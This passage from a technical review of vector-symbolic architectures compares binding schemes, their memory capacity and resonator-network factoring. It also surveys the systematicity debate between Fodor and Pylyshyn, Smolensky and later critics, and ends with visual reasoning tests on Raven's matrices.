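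The table counts elements, which take up different amounts of memory in different schemes. A binary vector with 750 elements takes 750 bits. An HRR vector with 520 elements takes 16,640 bits at the usual 32 bits per number, and 4,160 bits even at 8 bits per number. So XOR, though among the worst schemes by length, is probably among the best by storage. The study compared lengths because the resources actually needed depend on the hardware, and it acknowledges that this favours schemes with large elements.

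### Long chains and deep stacks

Pairs require only one binding per item. To test longer chains of bindings, *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* bound a vector of 1,024 elements to as many as 40 random vectors in turn, then unbound them in reverse order without any clean-up. Schemes with an exact inverse return the original vector perfectly, so the comparison covered only the three with approximate inverses. Vector-derived transformation binding (VTB) kept the result most similar to the original at every chain length. Circular convolution came second, slightly ahead of Multiply-Add-Permute with values from −1 to 1.

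Gosmann and Eliasmith, who invented VTB, found the same advantage over circular convolution, and also found that repeated binding changes a vector's length much less with VTB. Under circular convolution, repeatedly binding a vector with random vectors quickly shrinks it, and repeatedly binding it with itself makes it grow. Software can rescale the vector, but in a network of simulated neurons a short vector gets lost in the noise and a long one exceeds the range the neurons can represent.

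For flat lists of pairs, the two operations performed about equally well. Gosmann and Eliasmith stored pairs drawn from 1,000 random vectors and tested whether one member would retrieve the other, at four vector lengths between 256 and 2,025. They also tested tagging, which permutes the two members of a pair by different amounts and adds both to the sum. Binding stored about twice as many pairs as tagging. This contradicted an earlier study by Recchia and colleagues but agrees with the theory, because tagging adds two vectors to the sum for every pair instead of one.

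VTB did much better on stacks, in which every push binds the whole stack with the same vector. For the item hardest to read from a stack, the next table gives the cosine with the original that about 95% of retrievals should exceed, so the cosine for a wrong candidate has to stay below this value.

| Items in the stack | Circular convolution | VTB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
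| 4 | 0.114 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.216 |

Gosmann and Eliasmith's result is a reason to avoid ordinary random vectors in stacks, more than a reason to avoid circular convolution. They conclude that circular convolution is unusable for stacks of more than five items, but they used an ordinary random vector to push items, and Plate had already recommended a unitary one. With a unitary vector, any item retrieved from a stack of five has a cosine of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with its original, which is better than either column of the table.

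At a given vector length n, VTB also needs more neurons than circular convolution, because it takes n√n multiplications rather than about 2n. Gosmann and Eliasmith calculate that, ignoring noise from the neurons, circular convolution can distinguish more items in a five-item stack with up to 3,270 multiplications, and VTB does better above that number. When they include that noise, VTB does better with any number of multiplications.

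Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2016) tested a different kind of scale in *Biologically Plausible, Human-Scale Knowledge Representation*. They used spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, to encode WordNet, a large database that links English words through relations such as "is a kind of". This tested whether the method works with both a large vocabulary and noisy neurons. The capacity formulas imply that a large vocabulary is the easier kind of scale, as long as each concept's vector holds only a few relations.

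### A thousand pairs

Pence and colleagues tested the harder kind by storing up to 1,000 pairs in one memory, with a vocabulary of the same size. They compared 14 vector-symbolic architectures with their own memory design, orthogonal subspace carving.

In their memory system, a filler consists of p separate vectors, each with d components. A role or combination of roles is a set of directions at right angles to each other. To bind the filler to the role, the system removes the part of each filler vector that lies along those directions and rescales the rest to length 1. If the role is the direction (1, 0, 0), the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0, 0.8, 0) and then (0, 1, 0). The system then forms the tensor product of the p results and adds it to the memory, which has dᵖ cells. With d = 200 and p = 2, a filler has 400 numbers and the memory has 40,000.

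| Memory | Correct retrievals from 1,000 pairs | Numbers stored, including the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Best VSA, 4,096 elements | 13.18% | 4,100,096 |
| Best VSA, 8,100 elements | 35.88% | 8,108,100 |
| Subspace carving, d = 200, p = 2 | 99.77% | 440,000 |

The crosstalk theory, with noise of about √(k/n) in each score, predicts all three accuracies well if n is the number of cells in the memory. The highest of 999 wrong scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The right filler scores 1 on average and beats the highest wrong score about 13% of the time at n = 4,096, 35% at 8,100 and 99.8% at 40,000. The difference in accuracy therefore comes from the size of the memory, and a VSA with vectors of 40,000 elements should do about as well as the 40,000-cell memory.

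Pence and colleagues confirm this with Hadamard-derived linear binding, the best VSA in their test. It did slightly better than their own method, subspace carving, when its memory vector was as large as subspace carving's memory. But a VSA's fillers must be as long as its memory vector, so at that size a vocabulary of 1,000 items takes 40 million numbers, about 91 times the total for subspace carving. With 10,000 pairs, the VSA reached 97.19% using 3.4 billion numbers, while subspace carving reached 99.85% using 2.9 million.

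How much this matters depends on whether a system has to store its vocabulary. Subspace carving generates its role directions from a seed as needed, and a VSA could regenerate random fillers the same way, though this would take more computation. Vectors of +1 and −1 also need only one bit per element, which would reduce the factor of 91 to about 3 if subspace carving used 32-bit numbers. The advantage is largest when fillers are learned, because the system then has to store them at full precision.

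The projection explains little of the saving. In a separate comparison, a plain tensor product stored 1,000 pairs at 99% accuracy with 236,000 numbers in total, because its memory can also be much larger than a filler. The projection helps when a filler has several roles at once. Subspace carving performed the same with 48 roles per filler as with one, whereas a tensor product grows multiplicatively with each added role.

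### Is clean-up already a search?

Subspace carving has no unbinding operation, because the projection permanently discards part of the filler. To find out what fills a role, the system has to bind every known filler to that role and compare each result with the memory. Pence and colleagues argue that this is no disadvantage in practice. A VSA that unbinds gets a noisy vector, which its clean-up memory also has to compare with every known filler.

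The argument is sound for single queries, because in circular convolution and several other schemes each candidate gets the same score from unbinding as from candidate testing. When Pence and colleagues replaced unbinding with candidate testing in four VSAs, accuracy hardly changed.

Unbinding is still useful when the next step can use the noisy result directly. Plate's system can extract who ate from "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" without identifying the inner clause. Candidate testing would need that clause among its candidates, and a system can't list every clause it might receive. The argument therefore applies to queries whose answers come from a fixed vocabulary, which Pence and colleagues say is the usual case in symbolic reasoning.

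### When no part is known

Every query so far supplies one member of a pair. Suppose instead that a system stores an object as colour ∘ shape ∘ position and is given only the resulting vector. To recover the colour, it has to unbind the shape and the position, but it has neither. It therefore has to find all three at once, which is called factoring.

A system can avoid factoring by binding each feature to a known role, as in (colour ∘ red) + (shape ∘ square), because it can then unbind with "colour". But this adds two terms to the sum, whereas red ∘ square adds one, and a scene with several objects needs further labels to show which features belong to which object. Finding an item's position in a tree also involves factoring, since the position is a product of left and right turns.

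Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) calculate how many attempts and how much memory a blind search needs in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*. Four factors with 100 possible values each make 100 million combinations. Trying them one by one takes about 50 million attempts on average. Storing them all in advance, each as a vector of 10,000 signs, takes about 125 gigabytes.

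### How a resonator network searches

Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, proposed a method that considers many combinations at once. Let s = x ∘ y ∘ z, where all vectors consist of +1s and −1s, and each factor comes from its own list of known vectors, called a codebook. The resonator network keeps an estimate of each factor, written x̂, ŷ and ẑ, and works as follows:

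1. Set each estimate to the sum of all vectors in its codebook, so that it favours none of them. Kent and colleagues keep only the signs of this sum.
2. Multiply s by ŷ and ẑ. If both estimates were right, they would cancel the true y and z and leave x exactly.
3. Compare the result with every vector in the codebook for x. The dot products serve as weights.
4. Add up the codebook vectors with these weights and keep only the signs. This is the new x̂.
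5. Do the same for y and z, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In symbols, the update for x is

x̂ ← sign(Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ), where wᵢ = xᵢ · (s ∘ ŷ ∘ ẑ)

Binding distributes over addition, and the method relies on this. If ŷ and ẑ are each a sum of 100 vectors, their product is the sum of all 10,000 pairwise products, so a single multiplication tests every combination at once.

The first steps give very little information. With 100 vectors per codebook and 10,000 elements, the sign of the starting sum has a cosine of about 0.08 with each vector in it. After multiplying by two such estimates, the cosine with the true x is about 0.08², or 0.006, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The true factor is therefore only slightly more likely than the others to gain weight. But if ŷ and ẑ each reach a cosine of 0.5 with the true factors, the cosine with x rises to 0.25, or 25 standard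 deviations of the noise. This fits Frady and colleagues' observation that the estimates changed chaotically at first and then settled on the answer quite suddenly, all at nearly the same time.

Frady and colleagues used the network to find items in a tree with seven leaves. They bound each leaf to the turns that lead to it and used permutation to mark the depth of each turn. Multiplying the tree's vector by the vector for leaf c gives right ∘ ρ(right) ∘ ρ²(left) plus noise, where ρ is the permutation. The network uses a codebook of left, right and "stop" and needs one estimate per level, so a designer has to fix the maximum depth in advance.

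Their second example was a scene with up to three coloured digits. Ten digits, seven colours and nine positions make 630 possible objects and about 250 million possible scenes. The system encodes each scene as a vector of 500 elements. The network settles on one object, subtracts it from the scene, then repeats the process to find the next. The 630 objects are few enough to search directly, so the example demonstrates the procedure on a problem too small to require its efficiency.

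### Where the search stops converging

Kent and colleagues measured the network's operational capacity, which they defined as the largest number of combinations for which it finds at least 99% of the factors in no more than one iteration per thousand combinations. In their simulations, this capacity grew with the square of the vector length. It was about 100 times larger than that of the six other methods they tried, including alternating least squares, which repeatedly finds the best value for one factor while keeping the others fixed.

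Because capacity grows with the square of vector length, this method is much better than listing every combination, but it does not remove the combinatorial explosion. Vectors ten times as long can handle about 100 times as many combinations. Each added feature with 100 values also multiplies the combinations by 100, so it requires vectors roughly ten times as long. Capacity also drops, sometimes sharply, when one codebook is 10 or 20 times larger than another. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 grammatical roles would be far more unequal, although a system could try all 20 roles in turn.

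The network can also fail to converge. Unlike the other methods, it does not lower an error score at every step, so nothing guarantees that it will settle. Kent and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour as they increased the number of combinations:

- With few combinations, the network almost always settles on the right factors.
- With more, it often wanders without settling. When it does settle, the answer is still right.
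- With too many, it settles again, but on wrong answers.

Failures in the middle range are manageable because a system can detect them. It can also check any proposed answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with s. Every change that Kent and colleagues made to guarantee convergence made the network worse at factoring. They attribute its success to there being few wrong answers it can settle on. The other methods always converge, but often to a wrong answer. In a test with 64,000 combinations and 1,500 elements, the resonator network solved every problem, and the others failed on about 30%.

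Recent systems handle wandering by restarting the search. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) replaces some of the estimates with random vectors and restarts if, after 50 iterations, the estimates have not settled or their product does not match the target well enough. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) allows 80 iterations per attempt and several restarts, each from a different random mixture of the codebook vectors. It defines capacity as the point where half the trials succeed, so its figures are not comparable with those of Kent and colleagues.

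### Factoring without guesswork

Deng and Raviv's *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* replaces the search with an algorithm that provably finds the answer. The vectors come from an error-correcting code, a set of sequences designed to differ from one another in many places.

Each object has a sequence of N symbols, and any two sequences agree in at most K − 1 places. The system encodes each symbol as a block of N elements, using orthogonal vectors for different symbols, so an object's vector has N² elements. When the system adds the vectors of several objects, dot products within a block give the exact number of objects that have each symbol in that position. Deng and Raviv call these counts a histogram.

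The system then looks for sequences that fit the counts in every block. Suppose the sum holds t different objects. The sequence for any other object can agree with each of theirs in at most K − 1 places, so it fits at most t(K − 1) blocks. If t(K − 1) is less than N, that sequence fails to fit at least one block, and the system can reject it. With N = 128 and K = 4, for example, a vector of 16,384 elements can represent any of 268 million objects, and the system can recover up to 42 different ones from a sum. A known decoding algorithm finds the right sequences without trying all 268 million.

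This separates the objects but not yet their features. The code is linear, so binding two of its vectors produces another vector in the code. Deng and Raviv give each kind of feature, such as colour or shape, its own part of the code, and these parts overlap only in the neutral element. Each object can then be split into features in only one way, which the system finds by solving a set of linear equations, without having to update estimates until they settle.

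The method also tolerates some errors. When ten of 100 blocks are slightly miscounted, Deng and Raviv's bound still allows about 80 different objects for K = 2 and about 10 for K = 8. But the vectors must come from the code, so a designer cannot give crimson and scarlet similar vectors, as Plate did with people, and a network cannot adjust the vectors in training. They proved these results but did not test the method on vectors produced by a trained network.

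### Random vectors and real inputs

Pence and colleagues argue that results from simulations with random vectors should carry over to many VSA applications, because those applications also use fixed random vectors. This argument is reasonable for storage and retrieval when a designer chooses the vectors and the structure. Even then, the ranking of the schemes can depend on the task. VTB and circular convolution were nearly equal in the test with 15 pairs, but VTB was considerably better at the same vector length when *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* used the schemes to recognise 21 languages from their three-letter sequences. The letters had random vectors, but real text repeats some sequences far more often than others.

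Similar vectors also complicate factoring. Kent and colleagues describe a version of the resonator network that corrects for similarities within a codebook, and in their experience it can have a higher capacity on such vectors. They measured performance only on random vectors, for which the two versions perform almost identically when the vectors are long.

Simulations also start with the correct vectors, whereas a system that works from images has to produce them itself. Frady and colleagues trained a separate network on 100,000 images to turn pictures of coloured digits into scene vectors. The resonator network found every factor when it received exact scene vectors that were long enough. The trained network's vectors contained errors, which grew with the number of digits, perhaps partly because the digits could cover one another. The resonator network corrected many of these errors, but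 its chance of identifying every object fell as the scene vector became less accurate.

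## Arguments over whether the algebra solves the problem

Proofs and simulations show how many pairs a vector can hold and how often a system reads them back correctly. They don't settle whether a network that binds this way explains anything about thought or merely runs an ordinary symbol-processing program on unusual hardware. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about this since 1988, and most of their arguments have consequences that experiments could test.

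### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The second writes expressions on a tape and adds P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. Every "A and B" on the tape contains an "A", and one rule covers all conjunctions. The network's nodes have no parts, and relabelling them would not change how it runs. A link from "A and B" to "A" is no reason to expect one from "C and D" to "C".

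Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts and its processes respond to that structure. Their main evidence that minds are classical is systematicity. No native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, because each entry is separate. They expect animals to be systematic too, because it would be strange if a creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that honeybee navigation is systematic and takes this as evidence that bees have a kind of language of thought.

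The classical explanation of systematicity is that related thoughts have the same parts in different positions. This creates a dilemma for neural networks. If a network's representations have no parts, it doesn't explain systematicity. If they do have parts, and the network's processes respond to those parts, the network is only one way of implementing a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.

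Conjunctive features do not solve the binding problem. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on the features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. If it also switches on Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, the resulting set fits both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". This is the superposition catastrophe with clauses in place of objects. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. John-agent and John-patient also have only their labels in common, so a network that has one need not have the other.

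### Parts that appear nowhere in the vector

Smolensky answered with the tensor product. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses the example "Jack loves Jill". A network with vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and three grammatical roles can also represent Jill loving Jack, Jack loving Jack and Jill loving Jill, because it multiplies and adds any vectors in the same way. This explains systematicity, but whether the network is still only an implementation depends on whether the vector for Jack is part of the vector for "Jack loves Jill" in the classical sense.

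In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that Smolensky can escape the dilemma. By their definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" has written "Jack", but a network can hold the vector for the whole sentence while none of its units hold the vector for Jack. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the parts of such a vector are not there to cause anything, so the network's processes cannot respond to them.

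The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. In the earlier tensor product example, the filler (5, 2, 7) and the role (0.8, 0.6, 0) gave a table that did not contain the filler itself. Yet changing the filler's last element from 7 to 8 changes the last column of the table from 5.6 and 4.2 to 6.4 and 4.8, and unbinding then returns (5, 2, 8). Scientists ordinarily identify a cause this way, by changing it and observing the corresponding change in the output.

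A sum can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, and a linear network's response to the sum equals the total of its responses to the pieces, whichever split is used. Fodor and McLaughlin object on similar grounds that a vector has no unique decomposition. Guarini replies that nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a reader from dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine finds the words because its mechanism treats spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network finds the fillers because its connections unbind with particular roles. This reply works for tensor products with linearly independent roles, since each sum then has only one set of fillers. Fixed-length vectors also need a clean-up memory, because different fillers can give exactly the same sum.

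An experiment could test the causal dispute. A researcher would take a network's internal vector for "Jack loves Jill", subtract subject ∘ Jack, add subject ∘ Bill, and let the network continue. If the network uses the bound pair, it should behave as if its input had been "Bill loves Jill". If the pair is only an observer's convenient description of the vector, the network's behaviour should be unchanged or disrupted.

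Fodor and McLaughlin also assume that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present. Aydede observes that they offer little argument for this beyond asking how else it could work, and cites David Chalmers's claim to have built a network that is a counterexample. Plate's direct query of a nested sentence is another counterexample, because it never produces the inner clause. Tetzlaff defends the classical view that systematicity requires representations that literally contain their constituents.

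### Permitted or required

Fodor and McLaughlin have another objection, which does not depend on what counts as a part. As Guarini quotes them, they grant that Smolensky can wire a network so that it represents aRb ("a stands in relation R to b") if and only if it represents bRa. But he could equally wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. Systematicity is a general feature of minds, so in their view an explanation has to show why it must occur, not just that a design permits it.

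Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a category to guarantee systematicity, but that the narrower category of tensor product architecture does guarantee it. If a system has vectors for a, b, R and the roles, and always represents relations by binding and adding these vectors, then it can represent bRa whenever it can represent aRb. Hadley argues that Fodor and McLaughlin's appeal to natural necessity either fails or supports some networks as well as classical systems.

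The classical explanation also needs an assumption that a classical architecture does not guarantee. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive "the girl loves John" from a grammar in which "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase can come before or after the verb. A programmer could write an equally classical grammar with one list of names for subjects and another for objects. That system would still have parts and rules, but it could represent John loving the girl and not the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never treat subjects and objects as separate categories in this way, but that finding does not follow from having symbols.

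Both explanations therefore depend on using the same items in every position. A vector-symbolic architecture (VSA) builds this in, because its binding operation can bind any vector to any role. The operation is too permissive, though, because it can bind "loves" to the agent role as easily as "John".

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed for a similar problem. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know what the 20 words mean and how to combine them, while another might have memorised the 100 sentences separately. They behave the same until someone introduces a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker who knows the words can immediately understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

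The positions in this debate imply different results on the same test. A system with fixed binding and shared filler vectors should handle a word as an object even if the word has appeared only as a subject, with no further training. If Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is right, a network that has to learn how to combine words should give less uniform results. It might pass after one training run and fail after another, because nothing in its design requires it to pass.

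### Whether a noisy copy is an implementation

Even if VSAs explain systematicity, critics can still object that they merely implement symbol systems. Under Guarini's strict definition, a network implements a symbol system only if the symbolic description completely and precisely describes what the network does. Smolensky argues that networks with distributed representations do not meet this condition, because their exact behaviour follows from equations for individual units and the symbolic description is only approximately true. Guarini calls such a design split-level.

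Smolensky later defended his position in a 67-page paper. McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) and Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) each answered part of it. Fodor summarises Smolensky's proposal as the view that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees. If the explanation depends only on the trees, the vectors seem merely to implement them.

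For VSAs, the answer depends on the amount of noise. With 512 elements and three stored pairs, errors are so rare that the symbolic description is practically complete, and by Guarini's definition the system is very nearly an implementation. With twenty pairs, some queries fail, and which ones can be predicted from the vectors but not from the symbolic description, because the most likely wrong answers are items similar to the right one, as John and Paul were to Mark in Plate's test.

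If people bind in this way, they should make errors more often as a structure gains parts, and their wrong answers should tend to resemble the right ones. An abrupt limit on the number of items, with errors unrelated to similarity, would be evidence against this idea. Finding that people struggle with complicated sentences would not decide the matter, because Fodor and Pylyshyn already attribute the difficulty of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" to limited memory, which a classical system can also have.

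Aydede thinks the two sides have misunderstood what they disagree about. The language of thought hypothesis holds that mental representations have syntactic structure and that mental processes respond to it. Whether a system realises that structure by placing symbols side by side or by superposing vectors is a lower-level matter. On this view, a successful VSA would be a new and interesting kind of language-of-thought model, not an alternative to symbols. This is no objection to VSAs as a solution to the binding problem, since a network that implements a language of thought could still keep track of red squares.

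### Jackendoff's four challenges

In 2002, Ray Jackendoff posed four more specific challenges. He asked how a brain could create enough bindings for a sentence, represent the same item twice, use variables, and keep the same structures in working and long-term memory. Gayler answers all four with Multiply-Add-Permute. He distinguishes three levels of description: operations on vectors, the fixed circuit that carries them out, and the way a real problem and background knowledge enter that circuit. However, his answers are mostly about the operations.

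Suppose each of the roughly 160 relations in Jackendoff's sentence about the two stars is one bound term in a single sum, the vocabulary has 50,000 items, and the system should have a 99% chance of answering all 160 queries correctly. The formula of Frady and colleagues then gives vectors of about 12,700 elements, which is large but manageable. Speed is no obstacle either, because binding takes a single pass and works equally well on new and familiar items. Gayler conceded that a system for deciding from the input which bindings to make is missing. He proposes a memory that would settle into valid new combinations of familiar items, but only as a research aim.

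When a scene contains two stars, one little and one red, they need separate labels, as Gayler's earlier example showed. He computes each label by permuting the object's own description. If a = (type ∘ star) + (size ∘ little), the object's vector is ρ(a) ∘ a, where ρ is the permutation. This product binds every property of the object to a permuted copy of every property. To find the colour of the little thing, a system can bind the scene with ρ(size ∘ little) ∘ colour. If the scene has one little red star, it contains the term ρ(size ∘ little) ∘ colour ∘ red, and the query returns red. If it instead has a little star beside a red one, no such term exists and the query returns only noise.

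This works, but it requires many terms. An object with two properties adds four terms to the sum, and one with ten properties adds 100, whereas with arbitrary labels it would add only ten. Two objects with the same description also get the same vector. Gayler considers this reasonable, and including each object's position would usually distinguish them.

A variable can be a container for a value, equivalent to a role with its filler. Gayler also treats variables as targets for substitution. Binding x ∘ y with x ∘ b cancels x and leaves b ∘ y, so b has replaced x. Any part of a structure can serve as a variable in this way, but the substitution replaces every occurrence of that part.

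His examples contain x in every term, and the method causes trouble when some terms lack it. Binding (agent ∘ john) + (object ∘ mary) with john ∘ bill gives

(agent ∘ bill) + (object ∘ mary ∘ john ∘ bill)

Bill is now the agent, but unbinding "object" no longer returns Mary. To replace John and keep Mary, a system has to find the terms that contain John and treat them separately. The variables in grammatical rules also have types, so a slot for a noun phrase does not accept a verb. Gayler suggests that fragments of sentence structure could carry these restrictions, and that rules could emerge as statistical regularities in the substitutions that stored examples allow, but he does not give a mechanism for either.

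**Working and long-term memory.** Many networks represent the current contents of thought as a vector of activity and long-term knowledge as a matrix of connection strengths, so a structure has a different format in each memory. In a VSA, a structure is a vector of the same length in both, and the system can store it in one step by addition. Gayler lists biological mechanisms that might make the stored copy last, but does not model any of them. Capacity limits also mean that one vector cannot hold everything a person knows, so long-term memory needs many vectors and a way to search them.

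| Challenge | Worked out | Sketched or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bindings | fast binding of new items | choosing the bindings from the input |
| Repeated items | labels computed from contents | separating objects with identical descriptions |
| Variables | filling, reading, simple substitution | types, and how rules arise |
| Working and long-term memory | one format, storage in a single step | a lasting store of realistic size |

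Each entry in the middle column holds for any random vectors that are long enough. Testing the entries in the right-hand column requires a complete system that can parse sentences whose structure its designer did not specify in advance and can learn, from examples, that a verb cannot fill the agent role.

### The same filler in two roles

John Hummel, Keith Holyoak and colleagues object to using multiplication for binding. In their view, a person who thinks about dogs chasing cats and then about cats chasing dogs has the same idea of dogs both times. They therefore hold that the representation of a filler (dogs) should not depend on its role (chaser or chased), a property known as role-filler independence. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, take this criticism furthest, arguing that a brain that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve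 the compositionality of human thought and language.

The mathematics behind the objection is simple. For tensor products, the similarity of two bound pairs is the similarity of their roles multiplied by the similarity of their fillers:

(r ⊗ f) · (s ⊗ g) = (r · s)(f · g)

If "agent" and "object" are orthogonal, the pairs agent ⊗ dogs and object ⊗ dogs have a similarity of 0, even though they contain the same filler. Likewise, agent ⊗ dogs and agent ⊗ cats have a similarity of 0 if the vectors for dogs and cats are orthogonal, even though both animals are agents. Long random vectors in a VSA give nearly the same results. A simple detector that learns to recognise agent ∘ dogs will therefore not respond to object ∘ dogs. In this respect, the bound vectors are no better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-agent and John-patient.

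In a vector-symbolic architecture, a fixed rule connects the vectors for dogs as agents and dogs as objects. Unbinding agent ∘ dogs with "agent" gives the vector for dogs, and unbinding object ∘ dogs with "object" gives the same vector, apart from any noise. If a detector comes after the unbinding step, whatever it learns about dogs as agents applies immediately to dogs as objects. A conjunctive code with arbitrary units has no such step. So the architecture meets the third requirement for a solution to the binding problem, that a filler should have one vector in every role, only for processes that unbind first.

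A designer can make the bound pairs more alike by using similar role vectors. If the two roles have a cosine of 0.5, then agent ⊗ dogs and object ⊗ dogs also have a cosine of 0.5, but unbinding the agent also returns the object's filler at half strength. The designer can instead add unbound copies of the fillers to the sum. "Dogs chase cats" then always resembles other thoughts about dogs, but each copy adds crosstalk.

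Psychologists can test the objection by asking people how similar two unrelated things are, before and after they learn that both fill the same role. If sharing a role makes the things seem more alike, people are not judging similarity by comparing bound vectors whose fillers are orthogonal. They could still be using a VSA that unbinds the roles and compares them separately, so the result would count against only the simplest VSA account.

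### Binding by synchronous firing

Hummel and Holyoak instead leave the patterns for roles and fillers unchanged and use the timing of firing to show which belong together. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in step with the units for the lover, and the units for Mary fire in step with those for the beloved, but at a different moment. For "Mary loves John", the same units are paired the other way. The pattern for John is the same in both thoughts, so the code has role-filler independence without unbinding.

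However, the length of the firing cycle limits how many pairs can be held at once. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each pair needs five milliseconds to itself, only five pairs fit. A VSA also loses accuracy as pairs accumulate, but its designer can compensate by lengthening the vectors. Lengthening the cycle makes room for more pairs but slows everything down. As Kleyko and colleagues objected, the pairing also disappears when the firing stops, and Hummel and Holyoak's own model, LISA, uses conjunctive units to keep pairings in long-term memory. Nesting is also difficult, because a whole clause has to be represented by something that can fire in step with a role.

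Synchrony and multiplication make different predictions about the brain. If the brain binds by timing, the same cells should respond to John whether he loves or is loved, and changing when they fire, but not how much, should make the brain confuse who loves whom. If it binds by multiplication, some population of cells should respond to John with a different pattern in each role, and small shifts in timing should do little harm. Cells that respond to John in both roles would not rule out multiplication, because a VSA also keeps the unbound vector for John in its clean-up memory.

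### Where the vectors come from

The most basic objection to the algebra is that it needs separate vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and obtaining these from pixels or sound may be the hardest part of the problem. Greff and colleagues call this step segregation. Guarini's guarantee of systematicity and Gayler's answers to Jackendoff both start from a network that already has the vectors.

The objection applies equally to classical systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine also starts with its symbols on the tape, so the objection gives no reason to prefer tape to vectors. It matters more when VSAs are compared with networks that learn everything from data. Russin and colleagues point out that modern language models have no built-in constituent structure or variable binding, yet they write grammatical sentences and working computer programs, which many theorists thought required both. Researchers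 still dispute whether such models have become compositional or rely on imperfect shortcuts. By contrast, Gayler admits that a VSA's good performance depends on what the designer builds in, so training cannot make up for a poor design.

Using a trained network to produce the algebra's vectors does not automatically solve the binding problem. Suppose the network learns to turn pictures into bound vectors from training data that includes red squares and blue triangles but no red triangles. The algebra defines red ∘ triangle, but the network has never had to produce that vector and may have learned each combination as a separate case, as in a conjunctive code.

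Researchers can locate the failure by testing the same system twice on combinations absent from training, once with exact vectors supplied by the designer and once with vectors computed from raw images. If the system succeeds with the exact vectors but fails with the images, the algebra is sound and the trained network is causing the failure. If it fails with both, the problem is in the bindings or the operations that use them.

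## Visual reasoning tests of systems with built-in binding

Raven's progressive matrices are a nonverbal intelligence test from 1938. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last panel left blank, and the test taker picks the missing panel from a set of candidates. If the shapes in the first row have sizes 1, 2 and 3, those in the second have sizes 3, 4 and 5, and the third row starts with sizes 2 and 3, the missing shape should have size 4. For a vector-symbolic architecture, these puzzles test whether a trained network can turn pictures into correctly bound vectors, and whether binding then helps to find the rules.

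### RAVEN and I-RAVEN

RAVEN is a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles. It has seven layouts, which range from a single shape in the centre to a grid of up to nine shapes. Panels differ in the number, position, type, size and colour of their shapes, and each attribute follows one of four rules:

- *Constant*: the value stays the same along a row.
- *Progression*: the value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step.
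- *Arithmetic*: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.
- *Distribute three*: the same three values appear in every row, in a different order each time.

The answer choices in RAVEN can reveal the right answer, because each wrong candidate differs from it in a single attribute. If the right answer is a black hexagon of size 3, most candidates are hexagons, most are black, and most have size 3. A program can therefore find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute, without using the puzzle. I-RAVEN keeps the puzzles but balances the attribute values among the candidates. The deep network CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN and 46.1% on I-RAVEN. Random guessing among the eight candidates gives 12.5% on both.

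### From pixels to bound vectors

Hersche and colleagues designed their neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) for these puzzles. Every type, size, colour and position has a random vector of 512 entries, each +1 or −1, and an object's vector is the product of its four attribute vectors. The system computes the vectors of all 6,600 possible objects in advance and stores them in a fixed list.

ResNet-18, a standard image network, takes the pixels of one panel and outputs 512 numbers between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the sum of the vectors for the objects in the panel.

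To read the output, the system compares it with all 6,600 object vectors and adds up the similarities for each attribute value. The total for "hexagon" at a certain position, for example, includes hexagons of every size and colour at that position. The system converts these totals into probabilities, so an unclear shape might be assigned a probability of 0.9 for hexagon and 0.1 for pentagon. Listing every combination avoids factoring and is practical for 6,600 objects. For larger sets, Hersche and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a resonator network.

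### Rules as bindings

For reasoning, NVSA uses sparse vectors of 1,024 elements, divided into four segments with one active unit each. It encodes numbers by repeated binding, as Krausse and colleagues do for map positions. A random vector e represents 1, e ∘ e represents 2, and binding the vectors for 2 and 3 gives the vector for 5.

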